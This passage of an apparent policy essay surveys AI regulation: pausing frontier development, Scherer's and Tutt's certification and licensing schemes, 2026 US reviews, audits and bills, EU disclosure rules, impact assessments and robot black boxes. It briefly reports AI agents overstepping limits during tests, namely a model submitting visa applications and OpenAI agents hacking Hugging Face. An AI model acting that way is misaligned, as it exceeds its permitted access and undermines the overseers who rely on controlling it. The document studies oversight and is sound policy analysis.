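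But the conclusion depends on the gap between 80% and 60%, which each company estimates for itself. If a rival would be just as careful, a company loses nothing by stopping on this calculation, and even a small chance of persuading others makes it worthwhile. If every company believes it is more careful than its rivals, none stops. The calculation also treats stopping as all or nothing, while a company might pause for a few weeks without losing its position. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Nolan reported that its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

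Williams and Freund also answer the competitive argument by arguing that a company that paused at great cost would give governments a credible sign that the danger was serious, which a published report on risk is unlikely to do. Amodei hopes that a leading company can draw its rivals into a "Race to the Top" on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that such a company also draws them into a faster race to superintelligence.

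Amodei's critics disagree with him most about how long it will take to make AI safe. He considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes companies can build AI safely if they slow down somewhat. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume slowly only if that failed. The statistician Olle Häggström had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likened Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing down to 85.

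If Amodei is right about the time needed, American companies could delay for part of their lead, which he puts at 6 to 12 months at most, and stay ahead. If Lifland is right, a delay by one company or even one country is mainly useful as a way to start negotiations. Nobody has yet shown how to make superintelligent AI safe, so planning around Amodei's shorter estimate is the riskier choice.

Berg and his colleagues avoided much of this problem by asking every laboratory to stop at once. AI companies that tried to do the same might break competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Within days, four consumers sued the three companies and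 SpaceXAI, claiming they had illegally agreed to slow AI down. The plaintiffs relied on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

A government could remove this obstacle by permitting such an agreement or by ordering the pause itself. Amodei now wants Congress to pass a law letting the government block the training or release of a model that lacks adequate safeguards. He suggested that CAISI, the American testing centre, could decide when a pause was necessary.

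## Certification and licensing before release

Amodei's proposal for a law to block unsafe models has precedents. In 2016, Scherer suggested voluntary certification for AI systems, with heavier liability for companies that did not have theirs certified. A year later, Tutt argued that companies should need a federal agency's approval before selling some algorithms.

Congress enacted neither scheme. But in June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw two AI models, and by December a senator had introduced a bill to create an explicit licensing system for advanced models.

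### Scherer's optional certificate

Scherer's proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act would have created an agency with two parts. A board of governors, appointed by the executive with the legislature's approval, would write the rules and define AI. The legislature would have to ratify the definition because it would set the limits of the agency's power. A staff of AI specialists would decide whether particular systems met the board's standards on matters such as the risk of physical harm and how well people could control the system.

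A company that wanted a certificate would first test its system in a closed environment. The board might forbid testers to connect the system to a network, or to give it a robot body or 3-D printer that would let it affect the outside world. The company would then hand over its complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. The agency could certify a system for certain settings only. It could also offer a faster route for new versions, or for a system already certified for cars and now intended for aeroplanes.

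The agency could not ban anything, so the incentive to apply for certification would come from the courts. Under strict joint and several liability, a pedestrian injured by an uncertified delivery robot could recover full damages from any company that developed, distributed, sold or operated it, without showing that anyone was careless. A shop that only sold the robot might have to pay the full amount and then sue the developer for its share, which would make shops wary of uncertified robots.

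| The robot's status | What the pedestrian must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | That a company was negligent | The negligent company |
| Certified, but all the companies involved are insolvent | That a company was negligent | A fund run by the agency |
| Certified, then modified | Negligence by companies involved before the change, but only harm for those involved after it | Whichever of these companies the court finds liable |
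| Uncertified | That the robot caused the harm | Any company in the chain, which can then claim from the others |

Companies would probably argue over the third row, so a judge would hold a pretrial hearing to decide whether the robot still matched its certified design and, if not, who had changed it. After every successful negligence suit over a certified design, the agency would have to publish a report like those published after air accidents.

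Scherer presented this as a compromise that would make companies pay for the harm they caused without letting officials ban products. But if a certified robot hurt someone and nobody was negligent, the victim would get no compensation. Scherer thought that AI would often cause harm its makers could not have foreseen. Negligence is hardest to prove in those cases, so certification would protect companies most in the accidents that worried him.

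Liability also has little effect on a company that could not pay for the damage. A developer with $1 billion in assets has no more to lose from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. Scherer accepted that a stricter system, like the one for medicines, might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

Private organisations now offer optional certification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, an AI assurance company. It combines an established audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Customers may prefer a certified supplier, but the certificate does not change what a victim must prove in court. The closest later attempt at Scherer's bargain was SB 813, a 2025 California bill that would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-approved private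 body certified their models. It stalled in committee. Optional certification therefore counts as transformed, while the exchange of certification for lighter liability looks abandoned.

### Tutt's agency for algorithms

Tutt doubted that courts could fill the role Scherer gave them. If a hiring program rejects too many women, the cause might be a programmer's mistake, biased training data, or chance, and an investigator may be unable to tell which. Developers also copy and adapt each other's code for purposes the original author never imagined. Tutt concluded that lawsuits would be too slow and uncertain, and that an agency should examine dangerous algorithms before companies sold them.

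The agency would begin by sorting algorithms according to how well people could predict and explain them.

| Type | Tutt's nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White Box | Follows a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey Box | Not fully fixed, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black Box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, by matching or exceeding human intelligence |
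| 4 | Singularity | Can repeatedly improve itself |

Most algorithms would be simple enough to escape regulation. The scale works less well for the top three types. In 2025, chatbots passed a version of the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation. That would make them "Sentient" in Tutt's scheme, even though they are still black boxes and the test measures imitation rather than feeling. An algorithm's type is also a poor guide to its danger, because a black box that recommends films can do much less damage than one that runs a power grid. Tutt therefore wanted the agency to consider an algorithm's use as well.

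The agency's softer powers would include publishing standards for design and testing, and advising on how to divide liability between programmers, sellers and users. It could also require different degrees of disclosure. In the mildest form, an outside organisation might certify an algorithm's code or training data without revealing trade secrets. A company might instead have to describe in general terms how its algorithm worked and what mistakes it was likely to make, as firms that sell shares describe their business to investors. In serious cases, the agency could order the release of technical details even if state law protected them as secrets.

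The agency's strictest power was to require approval before sale. It could attach conditions, such as approving a car's automatic cruise control only for highways, and could punish a company that marketed it for other roads.

Tutt gave three examples of standards an applicant might have to meet, one each for share trading, hiring and driverless cars. A share-trading algorithm would have to predict, with 95% confidence, how much its returns would vary, and report this to investors. A program that screened job applicants could not under-represent any protected group by more than 20%, a limit he took from existing employment guidelines. For example, if it favoured 50 of every 100 men, it would have to favour at least 40 of every 100 women.

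He thought existing agencies were a poor substitute because one algorithm might both drive a car and fly a plane, and two regulators might then treat it differently. General-purpose models have since strengthened this argument against the AI100 panel's preference for separate rules in each field.

His main evidence was the history of the FDA. A 1906 law required honest labels and minimum purity, but companies could still sell most medicines without testing them. In 1937 a Tennessee firm dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and more than 100 people died, most of them children. The next year, Congress gave the FDA the power to review new drugs. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, after handing out tens of thousands of doses as an "experiment". While the FDA delayed approval, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused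 severe birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that drugs worked.

Tutt wanted the country to learn from these disasters before an algorithm caused one. The history supports his case for acting early, but drug approval is a weaker model for how to regulate AI. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and researchers can test it on a few thousand patients who resemble those who will later take it. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and changes every few months, and some users will try to make it do harm.

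The FDA, which also regulates medical devices that contain AI, has partly solved the problem of software that changes after approval. Under a 2022 law, it can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device, so the company does not have to apply again for each planned update. This works because the maker of a device that reads X-rays, for example, can specify in advance what it will change and how it will check the result.

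### How many miles prove a car safe?

Tutt's sample standard would require a company to show with 95% confidence that its driverless car was involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he based on American roads in 2012. The car would also have to cause fewer than 80 injuries over the same distance.

A car that only just fails, with exactly 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, could still get through a short test without a fatal accident by luck. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none is e<sup>−m</sup>, where m is the number expected over the distance. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 3, so the company must drive 3 ÷ 1.13 × 100 million miles, or about 265 million miles, without a fatal accident.

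A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12 years to cover the required 265 million miles. One fatal accident would raise the requirement to about 420 million miles, and two to about 557 million. Even a car twice as safe as the standard requires would have only a 22% chance of covering the first 265 million miles without a fatal accident.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has only recently driven far enough to attempt this. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. By then Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix for more than five years. In 2025 its cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes, which other people's vehicles appear to have caused. Under Tutt's wording,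 any fatal accident involving the car counts, whoever caused it, so Waymo would need about twice its present mileage.

No company could realistically have produced this proof before its first sale, because the miles come from running the service. Strictly speaking, miles driven with old software are not evidence about the next version. An agency that insisted on Tutt's standard would have blocked the release of a car that, by Waymo's figures, injures people much less often than human drivers do.

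Tutt's injury standard is far more practical. A car with no injuries would pass after 3.75 million miles, and one with six injuries would pass after about 15 million. An agency could therefore use injury data to approve a small service in one city, then extend the approval as the miles accumulated. California already issues permits in stages, from testing with a safety driver to paid rides without one. The FDA similarly keeps watching for rare side effects after it approves a medicine, because the trials before approval are too small to reveal them.

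Frontier models are harder to license on this basis because they have no unit of use comparable to a mile driven. A tester who saw no disaster in 3 million typical conversations could conclude, by the same arithmetic, that fewer than one in a million typical conversations ends in disaster, but that rate would not apply to a terrorist's conversations. The first disaster might also be too serious to accept as a way of measuring the rate. Testers look for dangerous abilities instead, which shows what a model could do but not how often it will do it.

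### Licensing reaches the Senate

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could take away the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, suggested a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

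The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework that September. An independent body would license and audit companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test its models before release and report harmful incidents. Victims could also sue the companies. The framework combined Scherer's interest in liability with Tutt's interest in approval, but no document shows that the senators drew on either.

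Congress did not turn the framework into law. In 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill that would have required companies to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying advanced models. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

In October 2023, President Biden acted without Congress and issued an executive order requiring any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to notify the government and share its safety test results. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. It did not create a licence, so companies did not have to wait for permission, whatever the results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CSIS's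 *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the Trump administration's main aim as beating China in AI, partly by removing burdensome regulation.

Altman had also changed his position by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Neither the political climate nor OpenAI's commercial interests favoured licensing at the time, so his testimony does not show whether he no longer believed in the idea or only thought it no longer helped his company.

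### A licence in all but name

The administration's attitude changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems.

Officials drafted an order that would have let the government examine such models for 90 days before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump delayed signing it in May after industry figures objected, including the investor David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. Newsday reported that developers could choose whether to take part. The order also expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

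Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export law lets the department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. This requirement can also stop domestic use if a company cannot reliably tell an online service's foreign users from its American ones. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

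That description is fair, although one withdrawal and one request hardly amount to a system. No rule required approval before release, but a company that had seen a rival lose its best models for 19 days had a strong reason to ask officials first, and the voluntary review gave it a way to do so.

This arrangement lacked most of what Tutt had wanted from an agency. It had no published standards, because the administration kept its testing framework secret. On 9 September a coalition argued that the framework "must be public", in a letter to Trump published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to publish the framework. Developers in the programme could presumably learn what the government expected of them, but outsiders could not check whether it treated every company alike.

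### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September the White House announced an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose xAI business develops frontier models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment and have outsiders assess their safeguards. A board committee at each company would review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

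The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a government task force, supervises the agreement. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the force took its first "action" in October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

The agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company promised to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, both to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce, by the same day, a timetable for technical controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January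 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and that there is no date for finishing an audit. The deadline also does not commit the companies to delay a model if an auditor finds a problem.

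The agreement also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai gives the examples of a firm that assesses safeguards it helped a company design, and one that agrees to leave the largest risks out of its review. Two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the history of financial auditing supports her argument. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while approving its misleading accounts. After Enron's collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect them.

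Opinions on the agreement differ largely over whether companies should write their own rules. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the agreement in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), consumer and AI safety groups had already asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

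### Three bills in Congress

A June draft of the Great American AI Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required outside audits of frontier developers and overridden some state AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Their FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from that draft, followed in July, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill, which did not propose a licence, would have put heavier duties on larger developers, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains.

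The proposals had become much stronger by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two new bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
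| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Trahan | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No release without approval | The government may block a model, but sets no binding safety standards | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary may block them |

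The MONITOR Act is closest to Tutt's proposal because a developer would need approval every time, not only when officials objected. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. Unlike Tutt's design, it would rely on outside organisations for testing, so the quality of approval would depend on rules about who may test and who pays them.

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release. This would close a gap in Tutt's scheme, which concentrated on sale and distribution. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, which a regulator of sales would not have been monitoring. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require meaningful human oversight of the company's research.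 It might then prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, which Tutt had placed at the top of his scale.

The draft also resembles Scherer's proposal in making developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. Hashim and colleagues don't mention reduced liability for models that pass the government's tests, so a developer would face both testing and full liability, which Scherer and Tutt had offered as alternatives.

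Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the wait the act's biggest problem. Several generations of models could appear in that time.

None of the three bills is likely to become law soon. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but in September Trump still opposed federal legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Tutt's approval agency therefore counts as stalled, although the government has already used the power to block models, which he thought only a new agency would have.

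### Objections to licensing

Some critics expect companies to capture any agency that licenses them, because the companies have the experts and the strongest interest in its decisions. Tutt replied that state legislatures are just as easy to capture, and that an industry finds it harder to capture two agencies with overlapping powers than one. These are better reasons not to leave regulation to the states than reasons to think capture is unlikely. Private testing may increase the risk, since a developer can choose the most lenient tester. A regulator could reduce it by assigning testers to developers and paying the testers from pooled fees.

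Licensing also favours large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over more customers. Many people suspected Altman of seeking this advantage when he asked for licences in 2023, although he wanted to exempt smaller developers. A capability threshold, or duties that rise with a developer's size as in the original FRONTIER Act, would protect most start-ups, but not a new company that wanted to compete at the frontier, where the rules would be heaviest. Desai warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller firms even under a voluntary system.

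The harm from delay depends on who has to wait. If one American company waits 30 days and its rivals do not, it may lose much of its lead, but if they all wait, only foreign developers catch up. Amodei put America's lead over China at 6 to 12 months at most, so a month's review of each model would leave most of that lead intact, while the 90 days in the first draft of the June order would have used a quarter or more of it. Licensing is also less useful once people can download models with similar abilities. Britain's testers found that downloadable models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, so blocking a closed model may do little more than give people a few months to repair software.

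Licensing could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where a developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could argue that requiring a licence unlawfully restricted its speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, made a similar argument in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. He sued because he wanted to publish his code, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that the code was speech and the licence an unlawful restraint on it. The court later withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again.

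The government could answer that it was regulating what the software does, not what it expresses. Another appeals court accepted this reasoning in 2001, when it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Weights are also much harder for a person to read than Bernstein's code. The Supreme Court held in a 1965 case about film censorship that even where the government may license speech, it must decide quickly and let a court promptly review any refusal. A licensing law with a 30-day limit and a right of appeal would be easier to defend than an open-ended order.

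The most serious objection is the risk of political abuse. An official who can block a model can also demand favours for releasing it, or punish a company for its opinions. Loesel's account of China, where safety reviews grew into an approval process that also covers ideology, shows how this might happen. Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two of them. The dispute does not prove the order was a punishment, but without published criteria Anthropic could not easily show that it was.

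Tutt hoped to protect his proposed agency by making it independent of the president. He admired the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director the president could dismiss only for good cause, but noted that a court had just ruled against this arrangement. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in 2020. All three current bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time.

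This is a weaker reason to reject licensing than it would be if the government left models alone, because in 2026 the government blocked models under export law and kept its testing framework secret. A statute with public standards, deadlines and court appeals would give officials a more regular power to block models, but it would also give a company some means of proving that officials had misused that power.

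## Disclosure, impact assessments and record-keeping

Some early proposals would have let companies and public bodies keep using AI if they told people about it, assessed its likely effects, kept records or let people challenge its decisions. Lawmakers found these duties much easier to accept than a licensing agency with the power to stop a product. The European Union has written versions of all these duties into law, though some do not apply yet.

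### Telling people they are dealing with a machine

In 1865 the British Parliament required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) proposed a similar warning for AI. Designers would have to make an autonomous system hard to mistake for anything else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction with a person or another machine.

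Driverless cars, for example, might carry special plates or a flashing magenta light so that other drivers knew what to expect. Phone assistants would have to answer more directly when asked whether they were computers. When Walsh asked Siri, Apple's assistant, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its status. Poker players would learn whether an opponent was a bot. Walsh found it harder to set a rule for computer-written text, because readers might want a label on a match report but not on a table of share prices. He conceded that the 1865 law had restricted cars more than safety required, which suited the railways, and that society might repeal his proposed law once AI was common.

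The basic idea dates back to at least 2010, when British researchers wrote that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) argued for making this and similar principles compulsory.

Etzioni made disclosure one of the three rules he proposed in 2017. Under the other two, people would be responsible for whatever their AI systems did, and the systems could not keep or share confidential information without the source's approval. He later expanded the list in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, published in Communications of the ACM. Its passage on disclosure cites Walsh's article, which is fair evidence that Etzioni's rule came from Walsh's.

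California passed the first well-known law of this kind in September 2018, after reports that bots had spread propaganda during the 2016 election. A 2018 article quoted in Slashdot's *Should Bots Be Required To Tell You That They're Not Human?* mentions Etzioni's rule alongside the work of California's legislators, but this shows only that both were part of the same debate.

The article drew on research by Madeline Lamo and Calo, who had proposed the robotics commission. They warned that a disclosure law might threaten free speech, because officials trying to prove that an account was a bot might have to unmask an anonymous person. California's law reduces that danger by forbidding people to use an undisclosed bot only if they mean to deceive someone in order to sell something or influence a vote.

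| Text | When people must learn that they are dealing with AI | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh, 2015 | At the start of any interaction | Possibly some routine text |
| Etzioni, 2017 | Whenever they deal with an AI system | None |
| California, 2018 | When somebody uses an online bot to deceive them about a sale or a vote | All other uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | By their first interaction with a system made to deal directly with people | Cases where it is obvious, and some systems for fighting crime |

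Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to follow it. A company whose chatbot answers customers' questions could comply by displaying a short notice. If it does not comply, it may have to pay up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to CMS's *EU AI Act transparency*.

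The European duty is much closer to Walsh's proposal than California's is. Like Walsh, the EU made designers responsible, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. But Article 50 protects only people, so it does not require disclosure when a company's purchasing bot bargains with another bot. It also does not require driverless cars to carry a special light. Mercedes-Benz got permission in 2023 to fit turquoise lights to some self-driving cars in California and Nevada, but it did so voluntarily.

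Article 50 also requires companies to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can detect, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Publishers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This exemption is generous, since an editor's quick look might be enough. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* explains that companies with systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

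Companies have a reason to resist these rules. In a 2019 experiment, Xueming Luo and colleagues had either a chatbot or a human worker call more than 6,200 customers of a financial firm. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers when customers weren't told what it was, but telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%. Customers may be less hostile to AI now. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues found in 2025, before the marking duty applied, that only 38% of 50 widely used image generators had adequate machine-readable marks. Repeating that survey would be a good first test of Article 50.

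The self-identification proposal counts as adopted in the European Union, at least for systems that deal with people.

### Assessing an algorithm before a public body uses it

A notice shows that an AI system exists, but not whether it is fair. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute proposed that public agencies assess the effects of the automated decision systems they already had, and of new ones before acquiring them. Agencies would publish the results, invite comments, and give outside researchers access to study the systems over time. People would be able to challenge an agency that had done a poor assessment or used a harmful system.

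Canada's federal government made a similar assessment compulsory a year later. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa. It does not cover private companies or systems still in a test environment.

Officials complete an online questionnaire, which now has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Each answer earns points, and the risk score as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level: level I up to 25%, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75%, and level IV above 75%.

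A department might want software to decide disability benefit claims. Its officials might answer that the software will use personal information and replace an officer's judgement, that its workings will be hard to explain, that applicants are vulnerable, and that a wrong refusal could cost someone months of income. If these and the other answers earn 54% of the possible risk points, the project is at level III. An outside expert must then review the system, and the department must tell applicants about it, publish a description of how it works and explain any refusal. Staff must take training courses, the department's most senior official must approve the project, and a person must make the final decision on each claim.

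The officials then answer the questions about reducing risk, such as whether they consulted the people affected, tested the data for bias, kept an audit trail and set up an appeals process. If they earn at least 80% of the points for these answers, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score, which lowers it from 54% to about 46% and puts the project at level II. The department must still get an expert review, give notice and explain refusals, but the software may decide claims without a person, and no senior official has to approve its use.

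This is a weakness in the design, because consultation and testing may well improve the software, but an applicant whom it wrongly refuses has still lost the human decision that level III would have guaranteed. The department that wants the system also answers the questionnaire itself. Fenwick McKelvey, a communications researcher, made related criticisms in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, questioning the questionnaire format and noting that the score left room for interpretation. An early draft, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, was stricter about level II and required a government review board to approve those projects.

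Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before the first use of many high-risk systems. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers that use AI to hire people are exempt, as are operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

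| AI Now's request | Canada's directive | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess systems before use | Yes, with a scored questionnaire | Yes, without a score |
| Publish the assessment | Yes | The regulator gets the results; public bodies enter a summary in an EU database, with exceptions for policing and migration |
| Give outside researchers continuing access | No, but experts review riskier systems before launch | No |
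| Invite public comments | No | No |
| Let people challenge the system | Departments must explain how to appeal a decision | The assessment must describe complaint procedures |

Canada and the EU both kept the self-assessment but left out the parts that would have given outsiders the most influence, so AI Now's proposal counts as transformed. Canada's tool has the same name as AI Now's, but the government credits only "best practices" and consultation, which is too general to show that the tool came from the proposal. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act derives more clearly from the data protection impact assessment that EU law has required since 2018. The Act lets organisations reuse parts of that assessment, and its 2026 amendment made this easier (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

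Canadian departments were slow to comply. Research Money cited a newspaper report that the government had received only one assessment, from the Treasury Board, which had written the rule. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the employment and transport departments and the national police had also used the process by 2024. But that year Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, published a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, when departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. The rule did not cover all of these tools, since some were experiments or did not make decisions about people, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many systems it did cover went unassessed.

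### New York City's missing list

In 2017 James Vacca, a New York City council member, introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used for policing, penalties and services, and let people test those algorithms with their own data. Officials and companies objected, citing security and trade secrets. The council instead created a task force to recommend how the city should oversee such systems, and it began work in 2018.

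The task force never received a full list of the systems it was supposed to discuss. The law gave it no power to demand one, and the city administration would not provide one. Members also spent months arguing about what counted as an automated decision system, since a broad definition might include an ordinary spreadsheet. Two academic members told the council in April 2019 that they could not make useful recommendations without examples. The final report, published that November, gave mostly general advice. The mayor created a post for an algorithms officer, which his successor abolished in 2022.

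The task force failed mainly because it depended on agencies that had no duty to disclose anything and some reason not to. Several of the best experts were already on it, including Meredith Whittaker, who had helped write AI Now's scheme, so better experts would not have saved it. The city has since required agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, which might have been a better first step.

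Since July 2023, New York has also required private employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and it lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. The missing audits and notices therefore do not prove that employers broke the law, and outsiders cannot tell which employers were exempt and which ignored it.

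Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### A flight recorder for robots

Investigators need to know what a system actually did, which impact assessments can only predict. In *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2017) summarised his and Marina Jirotka's proposal that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously record what the robot sensed and its relevant internal states.

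*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which an old woman collapses at home while her care robot wanders about without calling for help. Her family would want to know whether the robot knocked her over, failed to notice her, or noticed and failed to raise the alarm. If the robot kept a record, an investigator could compare what its sensors detected with what its control software did next. Otherwise the family would have to rely on the goodwill of the manufacturer, which might not know what happened either.

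Deciding what an ethical black box should store is the hard part. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) noted that researchers still had to determine which data it should record, how often and over what period, and how to protect people's privacy. A care robot's record would include much about the private life of the person it cared for. Winfield and three colleagues published a draft open standard in 2022, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, which covers sensor data, movements and control decisions.

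Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article specifies in detail what they must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. Organisations that use high-risk systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

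Article 73 also requires companies to report serious incidents. A company normally has 15 days after learning of one, but 10 if somebody has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

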